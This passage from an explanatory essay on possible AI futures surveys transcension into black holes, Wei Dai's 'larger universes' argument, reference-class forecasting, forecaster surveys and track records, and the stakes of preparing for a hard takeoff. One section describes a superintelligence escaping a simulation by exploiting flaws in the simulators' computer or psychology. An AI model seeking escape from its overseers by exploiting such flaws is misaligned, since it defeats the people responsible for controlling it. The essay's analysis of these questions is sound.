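Smart thinks black holes could be ideal places to compute, collect energy and eventually meet other civilisations. Time passes more slowly close to a black hole, so billions of years could pass outside while far less time passed for minds there. When two black holes merged, the civilisations in them might merge too. He thinks advanced civilisations would avoid sending messages to younger ones, because outside advice would make civilisations develop alike, leaving them less to learn from one another.

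Part of this has a basis in physics. Signals take less time to cross a small computer than a large one, and clocks near a black hole run slower than clocks far from it. But nobody knows how a mind could survive inside a black hole, and there is no way in known physics to send a message out of one.

The hypothesis also holds only if almost every civilisation behaves the same way. If each of a thousand civilisations has an independent 99% chance of turning inward, the chance that none spreads into space is about one in 23,000. Even within one civilisation, a small group that disagreed could leave and colonise the stars. Smart replies that turning inward is a regular stage of development, like an embryo's growth, and not a choice that each civilisation makes separately. But an embryo's growth is reliable because natural selection has acted on it over countless generations, and nothing similar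 has selected civilisations for turning inward. The absence of visible civilisations is evidence for the hypothesis, but it fits just as well with intelligent life being very rare.

### Universes larger than ours

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom pointed out how many lives a future civilisation could support with the resources of our universe. Wei Dai, an engineer who writes about decision theory, asked in the 2018 essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* whether even that is small compared with what else we could influence.

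Dai starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. If so, some universes have far more computing power than ours, and many of them probably contain simulations of us. A superintelligence descended from humanity could use some of its resources to search for these universes by reasoning about them. It might then escape into one by exploiting a flaw in the computer running the simulation or in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also let it out because they were kind, wanted company or had made an acausal trade.

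Dai adds that escape may not be necessary. If beings in a larger universe can predict our decisions and act on the predictions, our decisions already help determine what happens there.

Suppose a larger universe has a trillion times the resources of ours, and we have a one-in-a-billion chance of influencing how its inhabitants use them. On a simple calculation, that chance is worth a thousand times as much as our whole universe. This kind of argument is weak because anyone can win it by imagining a large enough prize. No observation could confirm the one-in-a-billion figure, and if it were one in a quadrillion, the chance would be worth a thousandth as much as our universe.

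Dai's proposal partly avoids this problem because people wouldn't have to risk anything on such a number now. The superintelligence would first have to establish that the search was worthwhile. Dai's advice for now makes sense even if Tegmark is wrong. Dai thinks the possibility makes it more important that AI be good at philosophy, since a civilisation that locked in a mistaken view of decision theory or value could miss most of what it might have achieved.

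### What each route assumes

| Route | Premises from physics or computing | Premises from decision theory | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Mature civilisations could afford vast numbers of simulations | None, though it needs a rule for estimating which group of people you belong to | Programs can be conscious; some civilisations survive and want to simulate people |
| Trade between two civilisations | Other civilisations exist beyond our reach | A prediction of your choice can give you a reason to help | Each can predict the other and cares about distant places |
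| Oesterheld's cooperation | The universe contains many similar reasoners | Your choice is evidence about theirs | They reason alike despite different values, and we can guess those values |
| Cosmic host | The universe is infinite or very large, or we are simulated | Beings can cooperate by modelling one another | The host has shared norms and cares whether we follow them |
| Transcension | Smaller, denser computers are more efficient | None | Nearly every civilisation turns inward, and minds can live in something like a black hole |
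| Dai's larger universes | Our own universe has limited computing power | Our decisions matter wherever someone simulates or predicts us | Richer universes exist and contain simulations of us |

Probably none of these routes depends on a fast takeoff. If we are in a simulation, we were in one before anyone built a computer. Partners beyond the reach of any signal cannot observe how quickly superintelligence arrived, and a civilisation could turn inward at any pace.

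Most of the routes require a mind far better than ours, whether to predict a particular alien civilisation, work out a host's norms or search for larger universes. Oesterheld's cooperation is a partial exception, because people who accept the reasoning could begin now, although they would be guessing what the others want. Contact with simulators might not require any intelligence on our side, since the simulators would decide whether to make contact.

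## Which future to expect by default

A 30-year-old choosing a pension and a government deciding where to build power stations both have to plan long before anyone can know how strong the software feedback loop is or whether an upload would be conscious. Most people use a shortcut: they compare AI with something familiar, dismiss long stories as unlikely, notice that a prediction sounds like religion, or insist that the other side prove its case.

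### What AI gets compared with

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to a new one to help predict it. If most railway projects have run over budget, the next one probably will too, even if its managers promise otherwise.

AI has at least two plausible reference classes. One is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, cars, computers and the internet. They suggest continuity, because average income in the United States kept growing by about 2% a year even as they changed daily life enormously. The other is farming and industry, which suggest a break from past trends because they made economic growth much faster.

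To estimate a chance from a short record, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then taking the share of successes. In the table, a "success" is a break in history.

| Reference class | Breaks so far | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries since 10,000 BC | 2 of 120 | 2.5% for the next century |
| Electricity, cars, computers and the internet | 0 of 4 | 17% |
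| The same four, plus farming and steam power | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The same history gives estimates from 2.5% to 75%, depending mostly on the choice of reference class. Even the row about centuries depends on the unit used to measure the time between breaks. If breaks come after a certain number of economic doublings, the next could arrive much sooner, because the economy now doubles far more often than it used to.

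People group farming with industry because both brought a break with the past, so anyone who adds AI to that group has already assumed that it will bring one too. A list of general-purpose technologies that starts with electricity has a similar flaw, because it leaves out steam power, which also spread through the economy and helped cause the Industrial Revolution.

A better question is whether AI would speed up growth as larger populations once did, by supplying more minds to have ideas. Electricity couldn't do that, but AI could if it did nearly all the work of research. The two sides disagree about whether it will, and reference classes can't settle the disagreement.

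Forecasters are divided over the comparison as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, 24% to an impact like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

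The experts thought AI was as likely to have an impact on the scale of electricity as one on the scale of farming or larger. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, both groups had raised their expectations, superforecasters by more.

### Detailed scenarios and vague ones

If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has only a 33% chance. People often miss this because details make a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations would happen. The second group gave the higher probability,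 although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

This is a good reason not to expect the exact plot of *AI 2027*, with its October press leak and its committee of executives and officials, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a hard takeoff, which could happen without any of those details.

The steps also depend on one another. An AI that had automated all AI research would be more likely than today's AI to find a way around a shortage of chips. If the first step has an 80% chance, the second 90% and the other three 95% each, the scenario's chance rises from 33% to 62%. There may also be several routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one works is 70%.

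Gradual continuation also requires several things to be true at once, because everything that might speed up progress has to fail or meet resistance. Forethought estimates a 20% chance that making more chips could not sustain accelerating progress, so the chance that software, chip technology and chip production would all fail to sustain it is at most 20%. On Forethought's estimates, that chance would be 3.5% if the three were independent, but they aren't. Even if one of them could sustain acceleration, governments might restrain it, or the acceleration might end before it caused a break in history.

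"Continuity" also covers a huge number of stories, so it is more likely than any one of them. A fair comparison needs claims with the same amount of detail. The plot of *A History of the Future*, with its revenge cults and office workers scrolling through the afternoon, is about as improbable as that of *AI 2027*. "Most institutions survive" should be compared with "most institutions don't survive", and counting steps does little to help us choose between those.

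### Does transcendence repeat religious hopes?

Uploading would offer life after death, and a superintelligence would be far wiser and more powerful than people. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." Some enthusiasts give a date for when superintelligence will arrive.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how this way of thinking developed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to thought, which he expected to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's version begins with the Big Bang. He argues that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a faster-growing one replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential. He expects intelligence eventually to fill the universe, and he has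 called the singularity our "destiny". Critics also see a resemblance to the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who wrote about evolution.

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his idea because it sounded like the biblical creation. They had reason to examine his argument carefully, but the evidence later supported him.

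Still, if someone badly wants to live forever, their confidence that uploading will work is weak evidence that it will. The charge is most damaging to Kurzweil's cosmic law, because a trend in computer chips can't show that the universe has a purpose. It is much less damaging to brain emulation research, which depends on evidence from microscopes and recordings. Wishful thinking also doesn't explain why Kokotajlo's group forecasts a takeoff that it thinks could kill everyone, although religions have predicted frightening endings too.

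Gradual continuation can also be a comforting belief. People have planned their careers, savings and children's educations around a familiar future, so they have a motive to accept weak arguments that it will arrive.

### Why informed people disagree

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how history and technology work, much more than about the technical details of AI. They divide those who expect a transformation into two groups. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought it inevitable even though nobody could yet say which technology would cause it. Bostrom claimed more modestly that it is likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

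The sceptics are a looser group. Fisher and Severini think the two camps differ mainly over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology takes in the long run. Knowing how today's models work doesn't settle any of these questions, so they want historians and philosophers to count as experts too. Their account fits Vinge and Kurzweil very well, but it fits the dispute over self-improving software less well, because researchers can measure, though still poorly, how much progress each extra unit of effort brings.

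Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the question by having several language models extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different guests, including some who had never met.

Optimists and pessimists about whether AI threatens human existence have mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

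LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion, so a listener who rejects one might accept another. Yampolskiy relies on a single nested argument, which is more vulnerable to the conjunction objection.

On jobs, too, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Values and definitions mattered much more for AI companionship, where one guest pointed to lower loneliness and another doubted that a relationship with a machine was the kind of connection people need.

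The sample consists of guests on one podcast, and 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to fill in. The result is still encouraging, because forecasts, unlike values, can eventually be checked against what happens.

Even people who agree on the forecasts can disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about whether high benchmark scores show that AGI is near, so both could predict next year's scores correctly without either changing his mind.

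### What experts and superforecasters expect

The LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

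These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For the experts, multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of AGI of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Someone with those beliefs should plan on AGI not arriving in the next decade, but would be reckless to ignore the chance that it does.

The question was also about whether most panellists would agree that AGI existed, which isn't quite the same as whether it would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute previously had to correct its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it presented a similarly worded question.

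Surveys of AI researchers are even more sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues note that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even if the definition of AGI stays the same. The median forecast for when machines will beat people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

A more recent survey, from December 2024, covered over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, less than two years later.

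### How well have the forecasts done?

Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated its progress most, and experts did somewhat better.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A famous open mathematical problem solved around 2054 | The Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
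| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earning about $65 billion |

The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted a development within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Critics who dismissed such predictions as hype often did worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

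Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Figures for business use suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption has also held up well so far. The sceptics have therefore predicted the speed of AI's wider effects well, despite predicting its capabilities poorly.

How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on when and how it is assessed. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. That April, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were just emerging or too early to test. By October, Todd put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

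A scenario with close dates can be alarming even if real progress is slower than it predicts. In the story, an AI better than any human at AI research exists by September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that would happen around the end of 2028, and at 90%, in December 2027.

In November 2026 the group behind the scenario sharply revised its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar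 work before 2028.

Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model was probably wrong, and Lifland and colleagues are still trying to find out why. The estimate is uncertain, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. But the new forecast doesn't rest on that estimate alone, because several simpler extrapolations also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

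*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little reason to adopt any one group's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

All these track records also cover at most a few years. They are decent evidence that people should expect faster AI progress than most experts did in 2024, but they provide very little evidence about whether property will survive superintelligence. Nobody has a track record of making predictions about uploading.

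### Who has to prove what?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who call a transformation inevitable have a heavy burden of proof. That is fair, because being certain of an outcome requires ruling out every way it might not happen. The same burden falls on someone who is certain that no transformation will come this century, but not on someone who gives a 30% chance of a takeoff and explains why.

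In court, the prosecution has to prove its case because people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Decisions about AI similarly depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion preparing for a hard takeoff, and this would prevent $500 billion of damage if one happened. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of a takeoff is above 2%, so the government needn't believe that one is likely.

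Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

The extra eight percentage points of risk mean about 65 million deaths on average, even if each catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity. If rapid progress has a one-in-five chance and preparation could remove a tenth of the extra risk, preparing would save more than a million lives on average. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for preparation to look pointless.

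Expecting a takeoff that never comes also does harm. A student might abandon medical training, a family might spend its retirement savings, or a government might take emergency powers and keep them. Delaying useful AI could lead to deaths too. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in a transformation can reinforce itself, because anyone who expects superintelligence to decide everything has a strong motive to build it first. A government that adopted hard takeoff as its default might therefore start a race that made the takeoff faster and more dangerous.

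For these reasons, it helps to separate what people expect from what they prepare for. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend deciding in advance which events would force a change of plan. Their examples include AI completing software projects that last several weeks by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 suggests that the second event could be close, although leading a project isn't quite the same as automating it.

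Many people inside the industry want preparations of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or agree on the chance of a runaway loop. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that they expect a takeoff, since a researcher who gave it only a 10% chance might still want to slow down.

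High stakes are a reason to plan for a possible future only if somebody knows what would help. Governments can track chips and test AI systems, and both would be useful in many possible futures. Nobody knows what would help if our world were a simulation about to be shut down, so even enormous stakes give no reason to plan for that in particular.

### Ten years, a century and ten thousand years

Even if the chance of a break in any one decade is small, the chance of at least one break becomes large over enough decades. The table shows the chance of avoiding a break if the risk per decade stays constant.

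| Chance of a break per decade | No break in 10 years | No break in 100 years | No break in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | Practically zero |

The real risk won't stay constant. It may be very high while people are first building superintelligence, then fall if they agree to stop or if some government locks in its institutions. But anyone who expects a familiar world in 10,000 years has to believe that the risk either is already tiny or will soon become tiny and stay that way.

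Over the next ten years, most people will probably still live under recognisable governments, own property and compete for land. This could be true even if takeoff is fast. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, courts, elections and housing markets could remain in place for some years afterwards. Mind uploading is unlikely by 2036, because even greatly accelerated neuroscience would have to wait for experiments to run. A hard takeoff within the decade is likely enough that governments should plan for one in detail, and people should be much less confident that their own profession will survive than that money will.

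Continuity in technology is a poor default assumption over a century. Even the LEAP experts, whose forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100. Some kind of politics or planning will still have to divide up resources in 2126, but it is unclear whether people will have much say. By most published estimates, human uploads would be possible by then, with or without help from superintelligence. It is harder to predict whether many people would want to be uploaded.

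England in 1750 is a useful comparison. Anyone there who expected the next ten years to be much like the previous ten would have been right. By 1850 the country had gained railways, telegraphs and factory towns but kept its monarchy, parliament and landlords, so someone who expected either no change or a complete break over the century would have been wrong.

Today's rate of economic growth can't continue for 10,000 years, because the economy would need more atoms than it could reach. Civilisation might end, stagnate, settle under one permanent set of rules, or become something we would hardly recognise. If it survives and keeps its technology, a world where most minds are digital seems more likely than one where nearly all are biological, because keeping minds biological would require almost everyone to refuse or forbid digital minds for hundreds of generations. A stable world government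 could enforce such a ban, so a mostly digital world is only a weak default. Even 10,000 years of research gives us no good reason to expect contact with simulators or other universes, because research can't make such beings exist or want to deal with us.
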